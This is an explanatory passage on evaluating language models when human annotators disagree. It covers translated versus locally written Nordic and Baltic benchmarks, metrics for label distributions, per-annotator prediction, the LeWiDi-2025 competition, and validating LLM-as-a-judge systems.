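Developers often translate an English benchmark to get the same questions in every language. This makes it easier to compare a model's skill across languages, but a Swedish translation keeps any questions about American law and adds none about Sweden.

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters by comparing 29 models' results on machine translations of MMLU, a large set of English multiple-choice exam questions, with their results on tests written in five Nordic and Baltic languages. They used Kendall's tau to measure how similarly the translated and local tests ranked the models. Tau is essentially the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

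| Local test | Language | Questions that depend on local or cultural knowledge | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skolprov (university entrance and professional exams) | Swedish | 14% | 0.89 |
| Exam-ET (school exams) | Estonian | 45% | 0.88 |
| INCLUDE (exam questions) | Lithuanian | 69% | 0.87 |
| NRK-Quiz (broadcaster's quizzes) | Norwegian | 86% | 0.85 |
| DanishCitizenTest (citizenship and residence tests) | Danish | 95% | 0.82 |
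| INCLUDE (exam questions) | Estonian | 17% | 0.72 |
| SwedishFacts (Swedish people and events) | Swedish | 98% | 0.51 |

The contrast is sharpest between the two Swedish-only tests, Skolprov and SwedishFacts, because both are compared with the same translated benchmark. That benchmark ordered about 95% of model pairs the same way as Skolprov, but only about 75% the same way as SwedishFacts.

Strong models tend to do well on all tests, so similar rankings don't prove that two tests measure the same knowledge. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each model's score on the local test from its size and its reading comprehension in the language, then checked whether adding its score on the translated test improved the prediction. It clearly did for four of the seven local tests. The evidence was weaker for the Danish test and the Estonian part of INCLUDE, and the prediction did not improve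 significantly for SwedishFacts.

Dependence on local knowledge can't be the whole explanation, since the Norwegian quizzes also rely heavily on it and the translated test still predicted their results well. SwedishFacts was also the only test with open-ended answers, which may partly explain why it differed. The safest conclusion is that a translated test is a good substitute when the local test covers similar subjects, but that developers should not use a translated test to measure knowledge of a particular country.

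These results compare models within one language, so they don't show how far one model's scores in Swedish and Danish are comparable. They do suggest that a model could get equal scores on the Swedish and Danish translations of MMLU even if it knew much more about one country than the other.

Unlike the answer to an arithmetic question, a judgment may change when the item is translated. Readers of a translated joke may not find it as offensive as readers of the original did, so developers who translate a benchmark of judgments need to collect new labels. *Multi3Hate* (2024) collected labels for 300 memes with captions in five languages, asking native speakers in five countries whether each meme was hate speech. The countries that agreed least had significantly lower agreement than randomly formed groups. However, each country's annotators saw the memes in their own language, so the wording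 may have contributed to the disagreement as well as the annotators' outlook.

### What developers need to publish

Researchers can investigate many of these differences afterwards if a dataset includes individual labels. MultiPICo, a dataset of Twitter and Reddit replies labelled as ironic or not, includes them for nine languages. According to *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), which describes a competition that used the dataset, 506 annotators gave 94,342 labels to 18,778 exchanges. The data include annotators' gender, age and ethnicity, so researchers could check whether the Hindi annotators were younger than the Dutch ones, for example, and reweight the labels if they were.

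Exchanges have about five labels on average, with a range of two to 21. Anyone estimating ceilings should first draw the same number of labels for every exchange, since a language with fewer labels per exchange would otherwise seem to have a higher ceiling.

Kappa alone is not enough for comparing languages. When Thellmann and colleagues had three people judge whether questions depended on local or cultural knowledge, all three agreed on 84% of Danish questions and 65% of Norwegian ones. Yet kappa was lower for Danish (0.25) than for Norwegian (0.44), because nearly all the Danish answers were "yes".

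For scores to be comparable, a multilingual benchmark should publish the following for every language:

1. The source of the texts, including which ones are translations and from what language. Scores on translated and local texts should be separate.
2. The number of annotators, in total and per text, with their countries and backgrounds and how the developers recruited them.
3. Every individual label, with an anonymous code for each annotator. The personal-data benchmark had no such codes, so nobody could tell whether its "first annotator" was one person or many.
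4. Some repeated labels from the same people, so that readers can tell inconsistent annotators from ones who hold different views.
5. The full rule for producing gold labels, including what happens to unresolved disagreements. Developers should also report how often a third person reviewed the labels and how often the gold label copied each annotator.
6. A range for the ceiling, based on the same number of labels per text in every language, along with percentage agreement and how common each label was.
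7. The change in scores under another defensible set of gold labels. Kulshreshtha and colleagues suggest publishing this as a "reference-sensitivity band". Theirs was 6.3 points based on the first annotator's work and 3.4 based on the second's.

Developers who want to compare a model's skill across languages also need some texts in common. A practical design would include a shared set of translated texts for these comparisons, with new labels in each language if the task calls for judgment. It would also include a separate set of local texts to test how well the model handles what people in each country write.

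## Scoring models when several answers are acceptable

When readers split 70–30 on whether a comment is toxic, developers can compare a model with three alternatives to the single correct answer "toxic."

| Target | What the model produces | A perfect answer for this comment |
|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | A share for each label | 70% "toxic", 30% "not toxic" |
| Each annotator's own label | One label per annotator | "Toxic" for Ana and Ben, "not toxic" for Carla |
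| Set of acceptable answers | One answer | Either label, if the developers accept both |

The label distribution suits questions about a population, such as how many readers will object. Individual annotators' labels matter more for a system that adapts to its user. A set of acceptable answers works well for open-ended tasks such as replying to a greeting, where many replies are good and only some are bad.

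Sets of acceptable answers are less useful for yes-or-no questions. If both labels are acceptable, every model gets the item right, so the item can't distinguish between models. Developers also need a rule for which labels to accept. If they accept any label that at least 20% of annotators chose, one annotator's mistake on a panel of five is enough to make a wrong answer acceptable.

### One comment, two models

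For the 70–30 comment, Model A gives "toxic" a probability of 99%, and Model B gives it 40%. Accuracy depends only on which label each model gives the higher probability, so A is right and B is wrong.

Cross-entropy uses the probabilities. For each reader, it takes the probability that the model gave to that reader's label and charges a penalty that grows as the probability shrinks. If p_k is the share of readers who choose label k and q_k is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

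H(p, q) = −Σ p_k log₂ q_k

Model A: −0.7 log₂ 0.99 − 0.3 log₂ 0.01 = 0.01 + 1.99 = 2.00 bits

Model B: −0.7 log₂ 0.40 − 0.3 log₂ 0.60 = 0.93 + 0.22 = 1.15 bits

Manhattan distance adds up the gaps between the model's shares and the readers'. For A that is |0.99 − 0.70| + |0.01 − 0.30| = 0.58, and for B it is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Perfect model | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
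| Accuracy | Right | Wrong | Right | A |
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 2.00 | 1.15 | 0.88 | B |
| Manhattan distance (lower is better) | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0 | A |

Cross-entropy heavily penalizes A for giving only 1% to a label that 30% of readers would choose. Manhattan distance penalizes a gap of the same size equally wherever it falls, so A wins narrowly. If B had predicted 45% instead of 40%, its distance would have been 0.50, and it would have won on both measures despite still predicting the wrong majority label.

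A perfect model doesn't reach a cross-entropy of zero, because cross-entropy is the sum of two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the readers' labels, which no model can change. D(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the model's shares match the readers'. The lowest possible score is therefore 0.88 bits for this comment and 0.29 bits for one that splits readers 95–5. An average of 0.6 bits could come from a perfect model on a benchmark where readers often disagree, or from a poor model on one where they mostly agree. Subtracting the entropy leaves 1.12 bits for A and 0.27 for B. This never changes the order of two models on the same items, but it makes scores on different items easier to compare. It requires a good estimate of the entropy, which small panels tend to underestimate.

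Manhattan distance can reward overconfidence when developers score models against the votes of a small panel. Suppose 90% of readers would call a comment toxic and five of them label it. A model that correctly reports 90% will have an average distance of 0.24 from the panel's votes. A model that reports 100% will average 0.20, because all five annotators say "toxic" 59% of the time. Cross-entropy and the squared gap avoid this problem because reporting the true share gives the best expected score under both.

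### Why calibration can mislead

Researchers often check a model's probabilities by measuring calibration, which is whether the model is right about as often as its confidence implies. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022), Baan, Aziz and colleagues objected to using standard calibration measures on items that people label differently.

The problem is clearest when a model predicts exactly how people divide. Suppose readers split 70–30 on every comment in a benchmark, and the model always assigns 70% to the more popular label.

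| How the developers made the gold label | Model's confidence | Model's accuracy | Apparent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random reader | 70% | 70% | None |
| Majority of five | 70% | 84% | 14 points too cautious |
| Majority of 25 | 70% | 98% | 28 points too cautious |

The model and the readers are the same in every row. To appear well calibrated against the majority vote of 25 readers, the model would have to assign 98% confidence to its answers. That is a fair estimate of how often it will match the gold label, but a very bad estimate of how many readers agree with it.

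Using one random reader's label removes this problem, but the model's shares can still be well calibrated across many items and wrong for each one, as Ushio and colleagues pointed out. Comparing the model's shares with the readers' shares on each item avoids both problems if the items have enough labels.

### Scores from fuzzy sets

In ordinary set theory, a comment either belongs to the set of toxic comments or it doesn't. Fuzzy-set theory allows partial membership, so a comment that 70% of readers call toxic can belong to the set to a degree of 0.7. In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2026) used this idea to design new scores for label distributions, including a "soft" version of the F-score.

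In fuzzy-set theory, the overlap between two sets is usually measured by taking the smaller of the two degrees of membership for each label. Adding these up for the 70–30 comment gives Model A an overlap with the readers of 0.70 + 0.01 = 0.71, and Model B an overlap of 0.40 + 0.30 = 0.70. When each set of shares adds up to 1, as here, the overlap equals one minus half the Manhattan distance, so the two measures rank models the same way.

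The fuzzy version is more useful when a text can have several labels at once. Suppose 80% of annotators see anger in a message and 60% see sadness, while a model reports 70% and 20%. The overlap is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The F-score is twice the overlap divided by the two totals:

2 × 0.9 / (1.4 + 0.9) = 0.78

The soft micro F-score adds up the overlaps and totals over all items and labels before dividing.

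Kurniawan and colleagues compared 14 training methods on six datasets, using six metrics. They consider the soft micro F-score one of the best metrics for data with label variation. It can also serve as a training objective, because it changes gradually with a model's probabilities. But models did better across the metrics when trained on the annotators' separate labels or on the label distributions than when trained directly on the new scores, which gives developers another reason to keep the individual labels.

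### Predicting each annotator separately

A label distribution doesn't show who disagreed. Two datasets could have the same distribution for every comment even if the same three people always dissent in one and the dissenters change from comment to comment in the other.

In *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran trained a model to predict each annotator's labels. A shared part, based on the language model BERT, turns a text into a list of numbers. A small separate classifier for each annotator, called a head, then uses those numbers to predict that annotator's label. Most annotators have labelled only some of the texts, so training adjusts a head only on texts its annotator labelled, while the shared part learns from everybody's labels. To predict a single label, the model takes a vote of all the heads.

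The researchers tested it on the Gab Hate Corpus, a collection of 27,665 social media posts. Eighteen annotators had labelled the posts as hate speech or not, with at least three labels per post. The researchers compared it with a set of 18 separate models and with a single model trained on majority labels.

| Method | F-score against majority labels | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| One model trained on majority labels | 57.3 | 20.5 minutes |
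| 18 separate models | 53.5 | 158.4 minutes |
| Shared model with 18 heads | 59.5 | 22.3 minutes |

Voting at the end therefore worked slightly better than voting before training, probably because majority labels can be inconsistent. If one panel finds a phrase hateful and another doesn't, similar posts get opposite labels even though each annotator is consistent. In one case, a quarter of the annotators labeled the post "Are the democrats guilty of treason?" as hateful. Only seven of the 18 heads predicted "hateful", so their majority vote was correctly "not hateful", while the ordinary model predicted "hateful".

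The advantage was less clear for emotions. With GoEmotions labels from 82 annotators, the model with separate heads beat the ordinary model on only two of six emotions. After the researchers excluded the 29 annotators with fewer than 1,000 labels, it did better on four, but the ranges of scores still largely overlapped. Some heads had no positive examples to learn from.

The design needs many labels from every annotator and a new head for each annotator, which is impractical with thousands of them. The researchers suggest one head per group of like-minded annotators as a compromise.

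### The Learning with Disagreements competition

Newer systems often avoid separate heads by showing a language model examples of how an annotator labelled other texts. In 2025, several of the 15 teams in the third Learning with Disagreements competition did this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* describes the competition's two tasks: predicting each item's label distribution and predicting each named annotator's label.

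Three of the four datasets appeared in earlier sections: the Conversational Sarcasm Corpus, the MultiPICo irony data and the first round of VariErr. For the fourth, which was new, four annotators rated 500 pairs of questions from −5 to 5 by how closely one paraphrased the other. They gave −3, −1, 4 and 5 to the pair "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?"

Earlier competitions scored distributions by cross-entropy. The LeWiDi-2025 organizers replaced it, citing research by Rizzi and colleagues that found it had several counterintuitive properties. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) also reports that they used Manhattan distance for irony and inference and Wasserstein distance for the two rating scales.

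Wasserstein distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another, where moving all the ratings by one point counts as 1. In one sarcasm item, someone says "hi!" and gets the reply "hi". Of four observers, two rated its sarcasm 1 out of 6, one rated it 2 and one rated it 3. If a model predicts a 1 from everybody, a quarter of the predicted ratings must move by one point and another quarter by two to match the observers' ratings, so the distance is 0.25 + 0.50 = 0.75. If a model predicts half 1s and half 6s, the distance is 1.75. The Manhattan distance is 1.0 for both predictions, although the second is plainly worse.

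The table shows the results of the three highest-ranked systems and of a baseline that gave every item the most common answer in the training data. Lower values are better in every row.

| Dataset | Opt-ICL | DeMeVa | twinhter | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Label distributions** | | | | |
| Sarcasm (Wasserstein) | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.835 | 1.170 |
| Irony (Manhattan) | 0.422 | 0.469 | 0.447 | 0.518 |
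| Paraphrase (Wasserstein) | 1.200 | 1.120 | 0.983 | 3.231 |
| Inference (adapted Manhattan) | 0.449 | 0.382 | 0.233 | 0.595 |
| **Individual labels** | | | | |
| Sarcasm (distance as share of scale) | 0.156 | 0.172 | 0.228 | 0.239 |
| Irony (error rate) | 28.9% | 30.0% | 31.9% | 31.6% |
| Paraphrase (distance as share of scale) | 0.119 | 0.134 | 0.080 | 0.362 |
| Inference (adapted error rate) | 27.0% | 22.8% | 12.4% | 34.5% |

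Opt-ICL, by Sorensen and Choi, won both tasks overall. They first trained a language model on more than 40 other datasets with plenty of disagreement, then on each competition dataset. To predict an annotator's label, they filled the prompt with as many of that person's earlier labels as would fit. Those examples produced large gains on every dataset. Adding annotators' demographics made almost no difference, as Orlikowski and colleagues also found for toxicity. Training on the other datasets first helped only with irony.

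DeMeVa, the runner-up, used ten examples per annotator. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, found that combining the predictions for individual annotators was enough to produce competitive label distributions. The top three teams all did this.

The third system, twinhter, used a much smaller BERT-based model but outperformed the other two on both datasets that had only four annotators. All three systems used the explanations that annotators had written for those datasets. An explanation usually reveals its label, so a system that could read the explanations for the items it was labelling would have had an easier task than a model given only a new text.

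The most discouraging results were on irony, where the winner mispredicted 28.9% of individual labels, compared with 31.6% for always giving the most common answer. No other system was significantly better than that baseline. Many of the 506 annotators had probably given too few labels for systems to learn much about their sense of irony.

The winner's Manhattan distance of 0.42 on irony may be closer to the best achievable score than it looks. If people split 70–30 on every exchange, even the best possible predictions would average about 0.33 with about five labels per exchange. PromotionGo, which trained its model directly for this metric by minimizing absolute error, scored 0.428 and tied for first place.

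Every annotator in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition shows how well systems can predict the labels of people whose earlier labels they have seen, but not how well they would predict those of new annotators.

### Do language models vary as people do?

If a language model could reproduce the human label distribution without such training, developers could estimate how divided people are without paying for hundreds of labels. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models could do this in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*. For each of 2,000 Reddit comments from GoEmotions, they asked each model 40 times which of 28 labels applied, at several randomness settings. They then calculated the model's share for each emotion as the fraction of its answers that named that emotion.

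They measured the gap with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no label in common. Model A's 99% against the readers' 70%, for example, gives 0.14. They also correlated the entropy of a model's answers with the entropy of people's labels, to see whether the model's answers varied more on the comments where people's labels did.

| Model | Divergence from human labels | Correlation of entropies |
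|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on GoEmotions | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.20 |

The human shares come from only three to five people per comment, so no model could get a divergence close to zero. For a quarter of the comments in the sample, no two annotators had chosen the same label, compared with 6% in the whole dataset. Suppose six emotions are equally plausible for such a comment and its three annotators each picked a different one. A model that correctly spread its answers evenly over all six would still have a divergence of 0.31.

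The four general models did much worse than RoBERTa on the same comments, by more than sampling error can explain. RoBERTa is older and far smaller than GPT-5.4-mini, but it had trained on GoEmotions. That training may have included some of the test comments, which would exaggerate its lead. Even on comments where all the annotators agreed, the general models' divergence was between 0.31 and 0.56, against 0.10 for RoBERTa, so part of the gap has nothing to do with reproducing disagreement. The general models often assign emotions that people don't see. Three of the four assigned disapproval too often, by 16 to 27 percentage points.

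The models did best on emotions that tend to come with obvious words. For gratitude, the correlation between a model's shares and people's ranged from 0.63 to 0.76, while for realization it was at most 0.18.

Qwen avoided large errors by answering "neutral" more often than people did, so its lower divergence doesn't mean that it captured people's differences better. On a second dataset, where people rated emotion on scales from 1 to 5, Qwen again had the smallest average error, but its ratings clustered near the middle, with about half the spread of the human ratings. The other models had larger errors, but the ratings from GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 rose and fell more closely with the human ratings.

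The correlation between human and model entropies, which Plank lists among the alternatives to accuracy, can mislead. If people split 70–30 between two labels and a model assigns them probabilities of 30% and 70%, the model matches the human entropy exactly but favors the minority label. Developers who use this metric also need to report a distance between the two distributions.

Inoshita and colleagues then tried to correct the models' shares using comments with known human labels. Isotonic calibration reduced the divergence by 12% to 14% for three models but increased it slightly for Qwen, and every corrected model still did far worse than RoBERTa. All four general models are small by current standards, so larger ones might do better.

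Asking one model repeatedly may also be a poor substitute for asking many people. In *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*, Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of getting varied answers on natural language inference: changing one model's settings, using different sizes of the same model, and pooling different models. Groups of models could produce label distributions similar to people's. But the models also made odd judgments that people did not, and their patterns of disagreement were different. Their explanations were longer than people's but much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models should not simply replace annotators where the diversity of human judgment matters. A similar overall distribution is weak evidence that models disagree about the same sentences as people do, and for the same reasons.

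### When can a model replace an annotator?

Many developers need a model to stand in for only one annotator, or to grade answers as an AI judge. They often report the judge's F-score or kappa, but there is no accepted threshold for a good enough judge. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test that a judge either passes or fails. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 items.

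The test checks whether the model is at least as good a substitute as another person would be, after allowing for the model being cheaper. A related measure, the average advantage probability, is the chance that the model's label is as good as or better than a random annotator's, judged, for example, by closeness to the majority label. Calderon and colleagues tried six models with four kinds of prompt on ten datasets, and at least one combination of model and prompt passed on nine of them.

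Passing is easier than it sounds when people disagree. Suppose three readers label comments that 70% of people consider toxic, and a judge calls all of them toxic. In a simple version of the comparison, developers set one reader aside and check whether the judge or that reader agrees with more of the other two. The judge does worse only if all three readers say "not toxic", which happens 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. The judge therefore does at least as well as the reader 97% of the time, while the reader does at least as well as the judge only 85% of the time.

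This judge is a good replacement for one panel member if the developers want to know the panel's majority label. If it replaced the whole panel, the data would no longer show the 30% who disagree. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version of the test that accounts for minority opinions in subjective tasks, and developers who care about the label distribution should use something similar.

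### When two grades are both reasonable

A rater may find two grades equally reasonable but have to choose one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, show that forcing this choice can make a good AI judge look bad. They contrast forced-choice questions, which allow one grade, with response-set questions, which let raters mark every grade they find reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, the later version, uses "rating indeterminacy" for cases with more than one reasonable grade.

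Suppose 20% of raters think that only "toxic" fits a chatbot's answer, 20% think that only "not toxic" does, and 60% would accept either. If f is the chance that someone who would accept either picks "toxic", the share of forced-choice votes for "toxic" is

0.2 + 0.6f

With f = 0.25 the share is 35%, and with f = 0.75 it is 65%. The majority label flips even though no rater's view of the answer has changed. An AI judge with exactly the same views as the raters would seem to disagree with most of them if it leaned the other way when it had to choose.

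Guerdan and colleagues' full model also includes slips:

O = F(Eθ)

Here θ gives the share of raters who hold each possible set of grades as their considered view. E contains the probabilities that a rater marks a different set by mistake, F contains the probabilities that a rater with a given set picks each grade from it, and O is the resulting distribution of forced-choice votes.

Forced-choice votes alone don't determine θ. A 35% share for "toxic" could come from the raters above, or from a population in which 35% accept only "toxic" and 65% accept only "not toxic". To distinguish the two populations, developers have to ask at least some raters for response sets. They could also add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both grades seem reasonable.

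The difference can change what a system does. Suppose developers block any answer for which at least half of raters choose "toxic". With f = 0.25, "toxic" gets 35% of the forced-choice votes, so the answer is not blocked. But 80% of raters would include "toxic" in a response set, so the same cutoff applied to response sets would block the answer.

Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models judge the toxicity of comments. The judge that common validation methods selected performed 34% worse than the one their approach selected. Existing datasets usually contain only forced-choice votes, so that figure seems to depend partly on assumptions about which other grades raters would have accepted. Their model of rating also assumes that all raters choose between reasonable grades in the same way, which is unlikely if some people lean towards caution.

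In conversation, many replies can be acceptable. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) describes UPHELD, a benchmark built on dialogues by professional writers. Language models wrote possible next turns, and five annotators compared each one with the writer's own turn. They rated how similar the two were in content and style, and whether the model's turn was a reasonable reply. The benchmark has more than 30,000 sets of these ratings.

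In one dialogue, a user asked how to check whether a printer was the default. The writer's reply gave brief directions for Windows and Mac, while the model's reply covered both at much greater length. An annotator judged the styles different and the content only partly the same, but still found the model's reply reasonable. A score based on similarity to the writer's reply would have penalized an acceptable answer.

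Subasic and colleagues had also tried asking annotators which of two replies was more reasonable. Annotators struggled to rank two reasonable replies consistently, so in the final version they answer yes or no instead. This probably raised agreement but, going by Guerdan and colleagues' argument, it also gives annotators who are unsure no way to say so.

Neither traditional automatic scores nor single AI judges reliably matched the human ratings. Combining several of these measures into one score improved the correlation with those ratings by about 30% in relative terms, so a correlation of 0.30, for example, would rise to 0.39.

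### Systems that have to make one decision

A moderation system must either keep a comment or remove it, so developers may object that predicting a distribution, or 18 separate opinions, is wasted effort.

The reply in *Dealing with Disagreements* is that a system can combine the opinions at the last step, when the developers know what the decision is for. Suppose a share p of readers find a comment toxic. Leaving it up does harm L to each of them, and removing it does harm R to each of the others. Removal does less harm in total when

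p > R / (R + L)

If leaving a toxic comment up is three times as harmful as wrongly removing an acceptable one, the system should remove any comment that more than 25% of readers find toxic, even if most readers consider it fine. If wrongly removing a comment is three times as harmful as leaving a toxic one up, the cutoff is 75%, and a comment that 70% of readers find toxic stays up. A majority label uses a cutoff of 50%, which treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Because the label doesn't record the share of readers who found the comment toxic, nobody can apply a different cutoff later.

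Separate predictions also help identify which posts a person should decide. On the Gab posts, Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran measured disagreement among the 18 heads by the variance of their predictions, which is 0 when they are unanimous and 0.25 when they are evenly split. The variance averaged 0.05 when the heads' majority vote matched the annotators' majority and 0.17 when it didn't. Sending the posts with the highest variance to a moderator would therefore catch many of the model's errors, but it would miss those made when the heads were nearly unanimous.

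The objection is still right that a benchmark for a system that has to decide should score its decisions, because a model can be closer to the readers' shares than another model and still fall on the wrong side of the cutoff. Guerdan and colleagues suggest measuring how often a judge and the human raters would make the same decision at a stated cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, the 70–30 comment should be removed, going by the readers' views. Model A, which predicts 99%, would remove it, while Model B, which predicts 40%, would keep it. With a cutoff of 75%, the comment should stay up, and only Model B would keep it.
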